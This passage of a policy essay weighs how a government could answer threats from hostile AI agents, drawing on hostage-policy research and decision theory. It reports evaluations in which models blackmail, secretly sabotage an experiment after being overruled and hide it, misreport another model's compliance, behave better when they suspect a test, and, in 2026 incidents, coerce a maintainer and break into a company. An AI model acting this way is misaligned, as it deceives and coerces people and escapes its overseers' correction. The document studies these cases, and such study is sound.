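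A model can learn to pass a well-known test and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training examples it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's systems during a hacking test, although Anthropic reports that it got a perfect score on the blackmail test.

In June 2026, Anthropic described the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. Both are Anthropic's judgements of its own products, and it acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action by itself.

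Lynch and colleagues looked for other kinds of failure in 14 recent models from six companies. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment because it would remove another model's ability to say it withdraws its consent. The project leader overrules the agent and restricts its right to post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19. In one run, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would restart it.

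Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs in total, though all of them sometimes blocked or changed the work and told the team. The researchers had developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the comparison may exaggerate how unusual that model is. Gemini's reasoning could still apply to agents that face a government, because agents that expect to lose an open contest have a reason to hide their resistance.

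In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to test a second model and report whether it had followed its operator's instructions. The second model had refused on ethical grounds, and the researchers told the first model that developers would use a "non-compliant" verdict to train such refusals away. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong verdict in all ten of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 made no errors. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a "compliant" verdict would count against the refusal, the models made no errors in 30 runs.

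This is some of the clearest evidence that a model's conduct can depend on consequences, because the researchers changed only what would follow from the verdict. The consequence concerned how future models would behave, not what would happen to the model giving the verdict, which fits the earlier suggestion that a threat to a system's goals may influence it more than a threat of deletion. A government should also be cautious about using one AI system to check whether another has kept a promise.

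### Playing a part and recognising a test

The models in these experiments may have been acting out a story. They learned from human writing, and a scenario in which a model finds an email about an affair hours before it is shut down strongly suggests that blackmail comes next. A high rate of blackmail may therefore partly measure a model's ability to continue a story.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. In the blackmail experiments, researchers prompted models to consider whether the situation was real, and those that suspected a test misbehaved less. Lynch and colleagues describe later work in which researchers suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test. Its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent, so the original rate of zero depended partly on recognising the test.

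The effect of suspecting a test is not always so clear. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Because of these problems, we cannot treat the rate of a behaviour in a simulation as its probability in a real crisis, which could be higher or lower. Comparisons between two versions of the same simulation are more reliable, because both are equally artificial. We can be fairly confident that the threat of replacement made blackmail more likely in the 2025 tests, but not that 96 per cent of such systems would blackmail a real executive.

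### Threats and deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

A crisis would involve repeated moves by both sides, which most of these tests leave out. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and secretly chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

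Threats mostly failed. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, which ranged from putting forces on alert to launching strikes. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of them, and after only 18 per cent of those that involved using tactical nuclear weapons or something more severe. Opponents typically escalated in response. The few threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would follow through. This is another reason for a government to prefer threats that it can carry out in small steps.

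No player chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even when losing. Players that retreated only used less violence. The mildest action any player chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. The side that chooses the more violent action gains territory from the other. A deal would save the players very little besides the forces they both lose in combat, so the game has almost no bargaining range and a concession just brings defeat closer. How much the threats mattered is also unclear. Measuring their effect would require comparing the 25 per cent with how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary moves.

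GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175, well below the use of any nuclear weapon, to 900, above the threshold for threatening a strategic nuclear strike.

In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack just before the deadline. The game's accident rule turned this into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack based on its opponent's record. A government that gave agents until midnight to release the grid could make the same mistake if it relied on their earlier restraint. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so we cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other details of those scenarios.

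The players' announcements were least reliable when the stakes were high. At low levels of violence, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its actions. In these games, a good record on small matters was a poor guide to later behaviour, which is a problem for a government that might want to try out small agreements with the agents before making a large one.

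Payne also had each model play against a copy of itself. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without either using a nuclear weapon. Each was a single game, but the first shows that copies of a model don't necessarily act as one party when given opposing roles.

The models were again playing assigned roles. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks, so when Gemini wrote that unpredictability was a useful tool, it was partly repeating those instructions. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, and that each kept its own style when it changed sides. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Both players in each game were AI models, so the games cannot show how a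 model would respond to a human government.

### A deal with Claude 3 Opus

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a 2025 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They tested whether they could stop Claude 3 Opus from lying to them by giving it a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do. In some versions, an objection could also earn up to $4,000 for causes the model chose.

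The model accepted a deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000 as promised. But the money changed its behaviour no more than did a chance to raise its objection directly with Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

Claude may have valued a hearing as much as a payment, or its training may have made it likely to accept any official invitation to speak up. In either case, the experiment differs greatly from a hostage crisis because the model was under its developer's control and held nothing that the researchers needed. It only had to reveal its disagreement, while the agents in the grid case would have to give up the access that protects them.

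A channel for objections might still be worth testing. In the sabotage scenario, the agent had lost its right to post before it interfered in secret. Researchers could run that scenario both with and without an open channel to see whether an agent that can still object is less likely to hide what it does.

Models also have reasons to distrust offers. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI at Redwood Research, points out that developers have a strong incentive to trick models into revealing misalignment. Researchers often place models in invented situations without telling them, so a model cannot easily tell a real offer from a test. Some researchers have therefore proposed standing honesty policies so that models can recognise real offers.

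Even an honest offer can give a model a reason to scheme or to stay silent. If a developer pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a model has schemed, the model might scheme to produce evidence it can sell. Salib points out that confessing may also lead developers to modify the model or keep it out of use, so the model could end up worse off by taking the deal than by staying silent.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

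The incident closest to coercion happened in February 2026. An agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives AI agents broad permissions, submitted a change to matplotlib, a software library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

By their account, the agent had a demand and a public channel, but it attacked without making a threat first. The maintainer therefore had no chance to avoid the attack by giving in, and only the prospect of further attacks could have pressured him. His rejection was the closest thing to an order to stop, and the agent responded by escalating. Its leverage was its ability to damage his reputation, which a government could not protect by disconnecting a machine.

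In a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, an AI agent used several false identities to pressure a software maintainer. This agent also had a demand and a way to communicate it, but it relied on deception and is not known to have threatened anyone. False identities make deterrence harder because the person under pressure may not know that there is an AI agent to deter.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they made no known demand or threat. They had a channel for messaging one another, but it was not meant for negotiating with Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have ordered them to stop during the attack because it did not yet know they were responsible.

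METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked. If that is right, warning the agents that the break-in would invalidate their scores might have influenced them more than threatening to delete them, especially since some agents took steps they expected to end their own runs. Nobody gave such a warning, so this is a guess.

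These cases show that agents can pressure people, deceive them and work together against a target. They do not directly test whether a state can deter an agent, because in none of them did an authority tell an agent what would happen if it continued and what would happen if it stopped.

### Could published crisis plans make models more hostile?

Models learn from what people write about AI, and much of that writing describes AI turning against them. Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that Anthropic has said the original cause of the blackmail was internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving. A government that publishes plans for a crisis with hostile AI adds to this text.

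*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such writing by training four versions of a small model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text without most of the material about AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents described AI systems behaving badly in one version and behaving well in the other.

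The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations, each with a choice of two actions. In one situation, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the system's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Situations that the invented documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
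| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Training on accounts of good behaviour had a much larger effect than training on accounts of bad behaviour, which had a small effect that did not extend to new situations. The benefit of the good accounts did extend to new situations, and part of it survived the further training that developers use to turn models into assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on accounts of good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

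The model that had read accounts of bad behaviour also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, perhaps because further training could more easily correct behaviour the model had already seen. But other ways of adding such text caused a lasting increase in misalignment in the same study.

The models chose between two written answers rather than acting in a crisis, and they were much smaller than those in commercial use. The invented documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and a policy paper of 10,000 tokens would be about two-millionths of that. A single paper is therefore unlikely to make models noticeably more hostile, though they may still learn what it says and use it to predict the government's response.

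The same arithmetic limits what a government could achieve by publishing a hopeful policy. Developers would probably have to add a great many accounts of AI systems handing back a power grid to the training data to make agents more likely to do so. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth of initial training, so a developer could try this without training a model from scratch.

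## What does the record of no-concessions policies against human hostage-takers teach?

Unlike the AI agents in the incidents of 2026, human captors have often held something a government needed and demanded concessions in exchange. Some governments respond with a no-concessions policy, a standing public rule that they give nothing of value to get a threat lifted. Researchers have studied these policies for half a century and still disagree about whether they protect anyone.

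### What the policy forbids

The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Nationals Taken Hostage Abroad and Personnel Recovery Efforts* (2015) bars the US government from giving captors ransom, prisoner releases, policy changes or any other concession. The government may still talk to captors, directly or through intermediaries, and may help private efforts to contact them.

The U.S. no-concessions policy binds only the government. In a review for RAND, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) notes that the United States has never set out to stop families and companies from paying ransoms. It has also let other governments make concessions to free Americans.

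The line between talking and conceding is not always clear. The Congressional Research Service (2015) reports doubts about whether talks count as a concession when captors gain prestige and recruits from the talks alone. AI agents could also benefit from talks alone, by using the time to copy themselves.

The directive defines hostage-taking as holding a person, so it does not cover a power grid. If a government applied the same rule to the grid case, it could ask the agents what they wanted, but it could not leave their servers running in return for the power staying on.

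The directive gives two main reasons for refusing concessions: they reward hostage-taking, and they supply captors with money and people for further attacks. Jenkins adds that releasing prisoners undermines the courts, and that giving in to political demands lets captors make decisions that belong to elected officials. A government might therefore keep the policy even if it did not deter hostage-taking.

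According to Jenkins, the U.S. no-concessions policy grew out of President Nixon's answer to a question about one case, rather than a considered plan for deterrence. In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. Asked about the case at a press conference, Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours later, the captors killed two Americans and a Belgian.

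### Why a promise never to pay is hard to keep

The usual argument for refusing to pay is that paying one captor encourages others to take hostages. An essay in War on the Rocks gives an example from the 1790s, when Congress sent $1 million to free ships and crews that pirates from Algiers had captured. Pirates from Tripoli then demanded their own payment, and over the next 20 years pirates seized another 700 Americans.

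The economist Reinhard Selten left future kidnappings out of his analysis. Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, considers a kidnapper who demands a sum D from a family that cares only about the present case. The family makes an offer, and the kidnapper then frees or kills the hostage. A calculating kidnapper gains nothing by killing, so Selten assumes that an offer below D may provoke an irrational killing. The probability of this is zero if the family pays in full and rises to a if it pays nothing. The police catch the kidnapper with probability q, and the family recovers the ransom if they do so after the hostage's release. If losing the hostage would cost the family w, the largest demand it will pay in full is

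D = [a/(1 + a)] × [w/(1 − q)].

Suppose a is 0.5, w is 90 and q is 0.25. The kidnapper can then demand 40 and expects to keep 0.75 × 40 = 30. If the kidnapper would lose 100 by being captured, the expected loss from capture is 0.25 × 100 = 25, so kidnapping is worthwhile. If the police raise q to 0.4, the kidnapper can demand 50 and still expects to keep 0.6 × 50 = 30, but the expected loss from capture rises to 40. Kidnapping then stops, even though any family that faced a demand would still pay it in full.

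A family that could bind itself to pay nothing would also prevent the kidnapping. But with q at 0.25, once the kidnapper has the hostage, the family loses 0.5 × 90 = 45 on average if it pays nothing and 30 if it pays in full. It would therefore break a promise not to pay, and a kidnapper who foresaw this would ignore the promise.

In the grid case, *a* is the chance that the agents would cut the power after a refusal even if they gained nothing by it. A habit from training could make them do this, even without anger.

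Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, ask when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate. In their game, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely an attempt to take hostages is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to make an attempt. If they capture hostages, the government either concedes or refuses.

Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, list four conditions that the pledge needs to end hostage-taking in this game, and they consider all four doubtful. The terrorists must believe the pledge. The government must know in advance how much it will lose by refusing. The terrorists must gain only from concessions, not from publicity or martyrdom. And the government must spend enough on protection to make attempts fail.

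The pledge is hard to keep because refusing can harm a government more than conceding would. Suppose the harm from conceding is 40, including the damage to the government's reputation, while the harm from refusing is 10, 30 or 100 depending on who the hostage is. The government will keep its word in the first two cases and break it in the third, even if it made the pledge sincerely. Captors who understand this will look for a hostage of the third kind. AI agents able to choose among many control systems could do the same, and might pick a power grid that supplies several large hospitals.

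Governments known for refusing concessions have sometimes given way. In 1974, Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot. In 1985 and 1986, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free Americans held in Lebanon. Jenkins notes that the kidnappers took more people while the arms were arriving, which gave them a stock of hostages to trade.

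A government can make its pledge more believable by making it harder to break, for example through a constitutional amendment or penalties for officials who concede. In the example, the government's loss from conceding would have to exceed 100. The government would then refuse even when refusing meant disaster, and it would suffer that disaster whenever the captors doubted the pledge or did not care about it.

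Sandler and Arce also describe a later model by Lapan and Sandler in which the government does not know how strong the terrorists are. The government does better by conceding to groups whose first attacks exceed a certain level than by never conceding, because a strong enough group would eventually force it to give in anyway, after doing more damage. Under this policy, the government will sometimes concede to a weak group that has spent most of its resources on one large attack. A government that knew little about a hostile AI system's strength could make the same mistake.

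### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The strongest statistical support for refusal comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared three groups: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for paying. Their model estimates how concessions affect later kidnappings, allowing for jumps in the kidnapping rate at unknown dates. They found that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group. Between 1978 and 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 per cent.

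In Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Sandler says that terrorists take roughly one more hostage for each one a government frees by giving in. If that is right, a concession moves the harm to someone else without reducing it. Despite the US policy of refusing to pay, terrorists had kidnapped 84 Americans since 2001, more than the citizens of any other country, but Sandler thinks the number would have been much higher if the United States had paid.

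The groups differed less than their labels suggest. Jenkins reports that between 2001 and 2013, captors obtained concessions in 10.7 per cent of cases with American hostages and 10.4 per cent of those with British hostages, compared with 23.8 per cent for the countries with a reputation for paying. The study therefore compares one group for which captors sometimes obtained concessions with another for which they did so about twice as often.

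Jenkins finds little evidence that the American policy deters kidnappers. One database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, are at the top of the list. Some kidnappers may not know the policy, and others may not believe it. Many have no reason to care, because a family or company may pay or because they want publicity. Unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly criminal gangs, carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings.

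He thinks there is better evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusals prevent it. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, and within about 15 months it had freed 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. But in Uruguay, where the government refused to negotiate, guerrillas kept kidnapping people, often for publicity and without making any demand. When Argentina's government took a hard line, guerrillas turned to demanding ransoms from companies, and the demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

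Jenkins thinks kidnappings fell mainly because governments caught the kidnappers and destroyed their organisations, sometimes by brutal means that he does not endorse. This is consistent with Selten's model, in which raising the probability of capture, q, can stop kidnapping even if families always pay. Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, and they attribute this to the large share of terrorists who were religious fundamentalists. The two findings are compatible if kidnappers who want money fear prison more than militants fear death.

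### What happens to the hostages

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Western hostages whom terrorists, militants and pirates held between 2001 and 2016. It finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage, but a large difference in the share who were freed. Jihadist groups freed about eight in ten hostages from the European Union, one in three from Britain and one in four from the United States.

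Loertscher and Milton (2015) find a similar pattern in *Held Hostage*, a study from the West Point military academy. Jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of those from other Western countries. They killed 32 per cent of their British hostages, while other kinds of captors killed 6 per cent of theirs.

Jihadist groups released French hostages much more often than American or British ones. Refusing to pay may not be the only cause, since the United States and Britain were also fighting these groups in several countries, but the groups were hostile to France too. New America also reports that more French hostages died after France moved towards refusal in 2010. But the numbers are small. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates took only eight Americans, of whom they freed two and murdered three.

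### Why the studies disagree

Brandt and colleagues ask whether kidnappings rise after captors win concessions. New America, like Loertscher and Milton, compares how often captors take people from different countries. Both results could be correct. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigners they can find, a French ransom may encourage them to kidnap more people of every nationality. A comparison between countries would not show this effect because all the totals would rise together.

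Each country's total also depends on where its citizens are. Jenkins suggests that captors may have taken more Europeans in North Africa because Europeans were easier to reach there. A fair comparison would divide each country's kidnappings by the number of its citizens exposed to the risk, but researchers rarely know that number. Comparisons over time have the same problem, because a group that expands into a new region may take more hostages and collect more ransoms without either causing the other.

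Governments also hide payments, so researchers may count a country that pays as one that refuses. There are few cases, about eight Americans a year on average in Jenkins's figures, and a single incident can distort the totals. Two incidents with 77 hostages helped put Turkey at the top of Loertscher and Milton's list.

I think the evidence that concessions encourage further kidnappings is moderately strong, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence that one country can protect its own citizens by refusing to make them is weak.

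### Bans on paying ransoms

The nearest digital case is ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. In 2021 North Carolina barred its public bodies from paying them or even communicating with them, which goes further than the American hostage policy. Florida banned payments by public bodies in 2022. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, a plan that needed legislation.

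It is hard to measure whether such bans reduce attacks, because victims often conceal attacks and criminals who cannot collect from a council may attack a private company instead, much as Argentina's guerrillas changed targets. According to Jenkins, Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for kidnapped people for a time, with little apparent effect. He warns that such laws may push negotiations into secrecy and make criminals of families trying to save someone.

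A ban is also weaker if other countries do not adopt it. *Closing the Gap*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that a strict worldwide ban on concessions would stop terrorists from raising money through hostage-taking, but that governments are not ready to enforce one. Sandler and Arce describe governments that let terrorists operate freely as long as they did no harm locally, which undermined other countries' efforts. Similarly, a country could let AI agents rent servers as long as they left its power grid alone.

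### Does the argument for refusal apply to AI agents?

All this evidence is about human captors, so applying it to AI agents is an analogy. Suppose that refusing the agents' demand leads to a blackout that costs B. Conceding costs K immediately, leaves a chance r that the same blackout happens anyway, and causes n further attacks that cost A each. The government does better by refusing if

B < K + rB + nA.

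If B and A are both 100, K is 10 and r is zero, refusing is better when a concession would cause more than 0.9 further attacks. Sandler estimates about one new kidnapping per concession, so refusing would be slightly better.

**Are there future hostage-takers to discourage?** Human kidnappers need time to recruit people and find victims. AI agents that gained something by seizing a power grid could copy themselves and try again, and other agents running the same model might also conclude that hostage-taking works. This would make n larger than with people. n might be smaller if the developer could identify the fault and withdraw the model, but agents built on other models could still follow the example.

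**Would AI agents learn of the precedent?** Jenkins describes kidnappers who may never have heard of the American policy. AI agents that can search the internet could look up a government's policy, and later models may learn about it in training. They could also learn that governments have broken promises not to make concessions. A secret concession would be hard to keep from other agents, because the ones that received it could tell them. Refusals might not spread as easily, because agents that failed might be shut down before they could report it, so the government would have to publicise its refusals itself.

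**Can the state bear the harm from refusing?** Governments have sometimes accepted the deaths of a few hostages. A long regional blackout could endanger far more people, so a pledge to refuse would be less believable. Protection can reduce that danger. If crews could restore the power by hand and B fell to 20, with the other numbers unchanged, refusing would be better whenever a concession caused more than 0.1 further attacks. The agents would also have more reason to believe the pledge, because the government would lose less by keeping it.

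Captors who free a person must capture someone again before they can make another demand, but AI agents that give back control of a grid could keep a hidden way back in. Ransomware victims have a similar problem. When Britain's National Crime Agency seized the systems of the criminal group LockBit in 2024, it found data belonging to victims who had already paid. If r were 0.5 in the original example, refusing would be better whenever a concession caused more than 0.4 further attacks.

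K may also be higher than with a ransom, because the agents could use the servers to grow stronger.

The biggest difference between human hostage-takers and AI systems may be in how a state can punish them. Jenkins credits arrests, more than refusals to make concessions, with reducing kidnappings, and a state cannot arrest every copy of an AI system unless it can find them all. A government that refused concessions without this ability would be relying on the part of the policy with the weaker record.

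A government can refuse concessions and still talk to hostage-takers. Dolnik (2003) compares sieges with kidnappings and finds that most kidnappings fail to meet at least half of the standard conditions for a successful negotiation. Negotiators have still resolved most of them, though presumably often with a payment. The grid case resembles a kidnapping because the government does not know where all the agents are, so poor conditions for negotiation would not be a sufficient reason to refuse to talk.

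### How the answer changes with the situation

If the AI system is still confined to its developer's computers, the case for refusing its demands is stronger than with human kidnappers. The developer can usually shut the system down, so it risks little by refusing, and a concession could give up control that it still has. This applies only to threats, and a developer can grant a model's harmless request without rewarding hostage-taking.

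The case for a no-concessions policy is weaker for agents that are loose on the internet and make no demands, because there is nothing to refuse. Announcing the policy in advance might still make them less likely to look for a hostage, but only if they wanted something a government could give them.

In the grid case, other agents may quickly learn that the tactic worked, and the agents making the threat may keep their access after promising to give it up. Both risks favour refusal, while the possible harm from a long blackout favours conceding. On balance, refusal is the better choice if engineers can restore power quickly. If they cannot, and many people would die, I expect most governments would break the pledge, and agents that know the history of such pledges may expect this too.

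The case for a blanket refusal is weakest against a population of AI systems with its own resources. Such a population could remain a rival for years, and a government might need to trade or settle disputes with it. The United States has made a similar distinction between human opponents. It exchanged prisoners with the Viet Cong and the Taliban while refusing concessions to groups it called terrorists, and Jenkins notes that it never meant the no-concessions policy to end wartime exchanges. A government could likewise bargain with AI systems over lasting terms while refusing concessions for the return of anything they had seized.

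## How should a state answer threats from an opponent that can predict its policy?

AI agents that can look up a government's policy and past conduct may be able to predict its response before deciding whether to threaten it. The policy would then affect how many threats the government receives as well as how each one ends. Most of the theory concerns ideal reasoners, or AI systems that deal with one another. Applying it to a state is an analogy that nobody has tested in a real crisis.

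### The case for never yielding

In the grid case, suppose the government loses 10 if it leaves the servers on and 100 if there is a blackout. An official who considers only the choice at hand will concede. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe this reasoning about blackmail as "Paying up is bad, but refusing is worse, so I'll pay up." They prefer to compare policies, which are rules for what to do in each possible situation. Agents that can foresee the government's response will threaten it only if it would concede. Refusing is therefore the better policy, even though it is the worse response to a threat that has already arrived.

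*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) builds a general theory on this idea and illustrates it with Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. People who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for people who take both.

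In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a closed box alone or also take an open box holding a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected the person to leave the open one. Causal decision theory considers only what an act can cause, so it recommends taking both boxes, because the closed box has already been filled or left empty. Functional decision theory recommends the choice that would be best as the output of the person's decision procedure. The predictor worked out that output before deciding whether to fill the box, so the contents depend on it, although nothing travels back in time, and the person should take only the closed box. By the same reasoning, a government should refuse to give in even after it has been threatened, because agents that can predict its policy would seldom threaten a government that refuses even then.

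Causal decision theory and functional decision theory both recommend that the government bind itself before a crisis if it can, since a binding promise made in advance can change what the AI agents expect. They differ on what it should do if it has made no such promise and now faces a threat. Causal decision theory recommends conceding if that would leave it better off than resisting, while functional decision theory recommends acting as it would have bound itself to act.

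Yudkowsky and Soares also describe blackmail that takes money only from people who would pay. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1 million of damage to her house. A predictor known for its honesty then writes to ask for $1,000, saying it sends this letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she will not. Paying is therefore evidence that the house has no termites, but it has no effect on whether they are there. A homeowner who would pay loses $1,000 whenever the rumour is false, while one who would refuse never loses it. AI agents could send a government an equally honest message about whether they had broken into its networks, and officials would have to ask whether paying could change that.

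### What the argument needs

The opponent has to predict accurately. Suppose that the agents misjudge the government with probability e, that a concession costs the government K, and that a refused threat costs it H. A government that always refuses suffers the harm with probability e, and one that always concedes pays K with probability 1 − e. Refusing costs less on average only if

e < K/(H + K).

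With K at 10, the agents can be wrong up to about 9 per cent of the time if H is 100, but only about 1 per cent if H is 1,000. The larger the disaster, the more the government relies on its opponent's skill at prediction, but in Payne's simulated nuclear crises one model badly misjudged another shortly before a large attack. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody yet has a general method for working out which facts depend on a decision procedure. It is therefore unclear how far an agent's forecast would follow a real government's choice.

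The policy also works only if the opponent makes threats because it expects to gain from them. An opponent that would cut the power anyway will do so whatever the policy is. A commenter on Samin's online essay *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* compares such an opponent to a boulder rolling towards a car. The driver should swerve, because the boulder does not respond to what drivers do. But if drivers swerve for boulders, an opponent that does respond to policy has a reason to pretend that it doesn't.

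The agents in the grid case could hand control of the circuit breakers to a simple program that cuts the power at midnight unless their servers are running, and then give up their own ability to stop it. Samin replies that one should swerve for natural boulders but not for boulders someone made to exploit people who swerve. During a crisis, a government might not be able to tell a deliberate device from a malfunction.

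The government also needs to distinguish threats from hard bargaining. A lender who tells a borrower to pay the mortgage or lose the house would repossess the house for the money even if the warning influenced no one, so a borrower who refuses on principle will lose it. Samin accepts that such a demand is not a threat in his sense, because the lender is serving its own interests, not harming the borrower merely to extract a payment.

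In the grid case, the agents would be bargaining hard if they had been doing useful work for the grid operator and said they would stop unless they got more servers. Cutting the power is a threat if they have no other reason to do it. If a blackout would also hide their movements, they might cause one anyway, and then refusing their demands would not deter them. A government could turn down deals it should accept by applying the rule too widely, or reward extortion by applying it too narrowly.

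### Yielding just rarely enough

A government that never yields suffers the full harm each time deterrence fails. Samin proposes yielding some of the time, but too rarely for the opponent to gain by making threats. He starts from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. Suppose an even split is fair. A responder who rejects anything below $5 gives proposers a reason to be fair but gets nothing from those who offer less.

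Samin's alternative, which he takes from a story by Yudkowsky, is to accept an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so he averages slightly less than the $5 he would get from an even split. By the same reasoning, the responder can accept an offer of $1 with a probability slightly below 5/9. The responder then usually gets something from an unfair proposer, who still does worse than if he had offered an even split.

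The same reasoning gives a rule for threats. Let g be what the agents gain if the government yields, let c be what it costs them to carry out a threat that the government has refused, and let y be the probability that it yields. Threatening brings them yg − (1 − y)c on average. This is no better than leaving the government alone if

y ≤ c/(g + c).

If g is 4 and c is 1, the limit is 0.2. When the government yields with probability 0.2, the agents expect 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 from a threat. If it yields less often, they expect to lose by making one.

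The limit is much lower when the agents lose little by carrying out a threat. If they can cut the power with one command and lose 0.1 by doing so, the government can yield only about 2 per cent of the time. If the blackout would shut down many of the agents' own servers, a loss of 4, the limit rises to 50 per cent.

The government can also raise the limit by giving the agents something to lose. If they would get f only by making no threat, the limit becomes (c + f)/(g + c). If f is 1 and g and c keep their original values, the government could yield 40 per cent of the time instead of 20. The same formula applies to the ultimatum game, where c is zero and f is the fair $5.

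The government can still lose heavily under this rule if the agents threaten anyway. With a limit of 0.2, it refuses 80 per cent of the time and then suffers the blackout. Its average loss from each threat is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 82, compared with 100 if it never yields and 10 if it always does. The rule therefore beats always yielding only if it prevents about 88 per cent of the threats that a government known to yield would receive. If the harm from a refused threat is 1,000, it has to prevent nearly 99 per cent of them. When the harm is the death of most of a country's population, the rule is hardly a compromise between yielding and refusing, because each threat still brings an 80 per cent chance of that harm.

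The rule can fail if the government misjudges the agents' payoffs. If it estimates c at 1 and yields 20 per cent of the time, but the agents actually lose only 0.25 by carrying out the threat, they expect to gain 0.6 from each threat. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about an opponent's payoffs to refuse outright. A government in the first days of a crisis would know little about g or c, so in practice the middle course may amount to never yielding.

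Commenters on the essay also point out that an opponent can ask again. If the government made a new draw for each of five messages, with a 20 per cent chance of yielding each time, it would have a 67 per cent chance of yielding at least once. If the responder in the ultimatum game instead accepts only a fair split after rejecting one unfair offer, a proposer can ask for $9, get it about half the time, and fall back on $5 otherwise, for an average of $7. The government could make one draw for the whole dispute, but each copy of an agent could claim to be a new party. New information can also give both sides an honest reason to reopen talks, and an opponent can pretend to have it.

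### Racing to commit first

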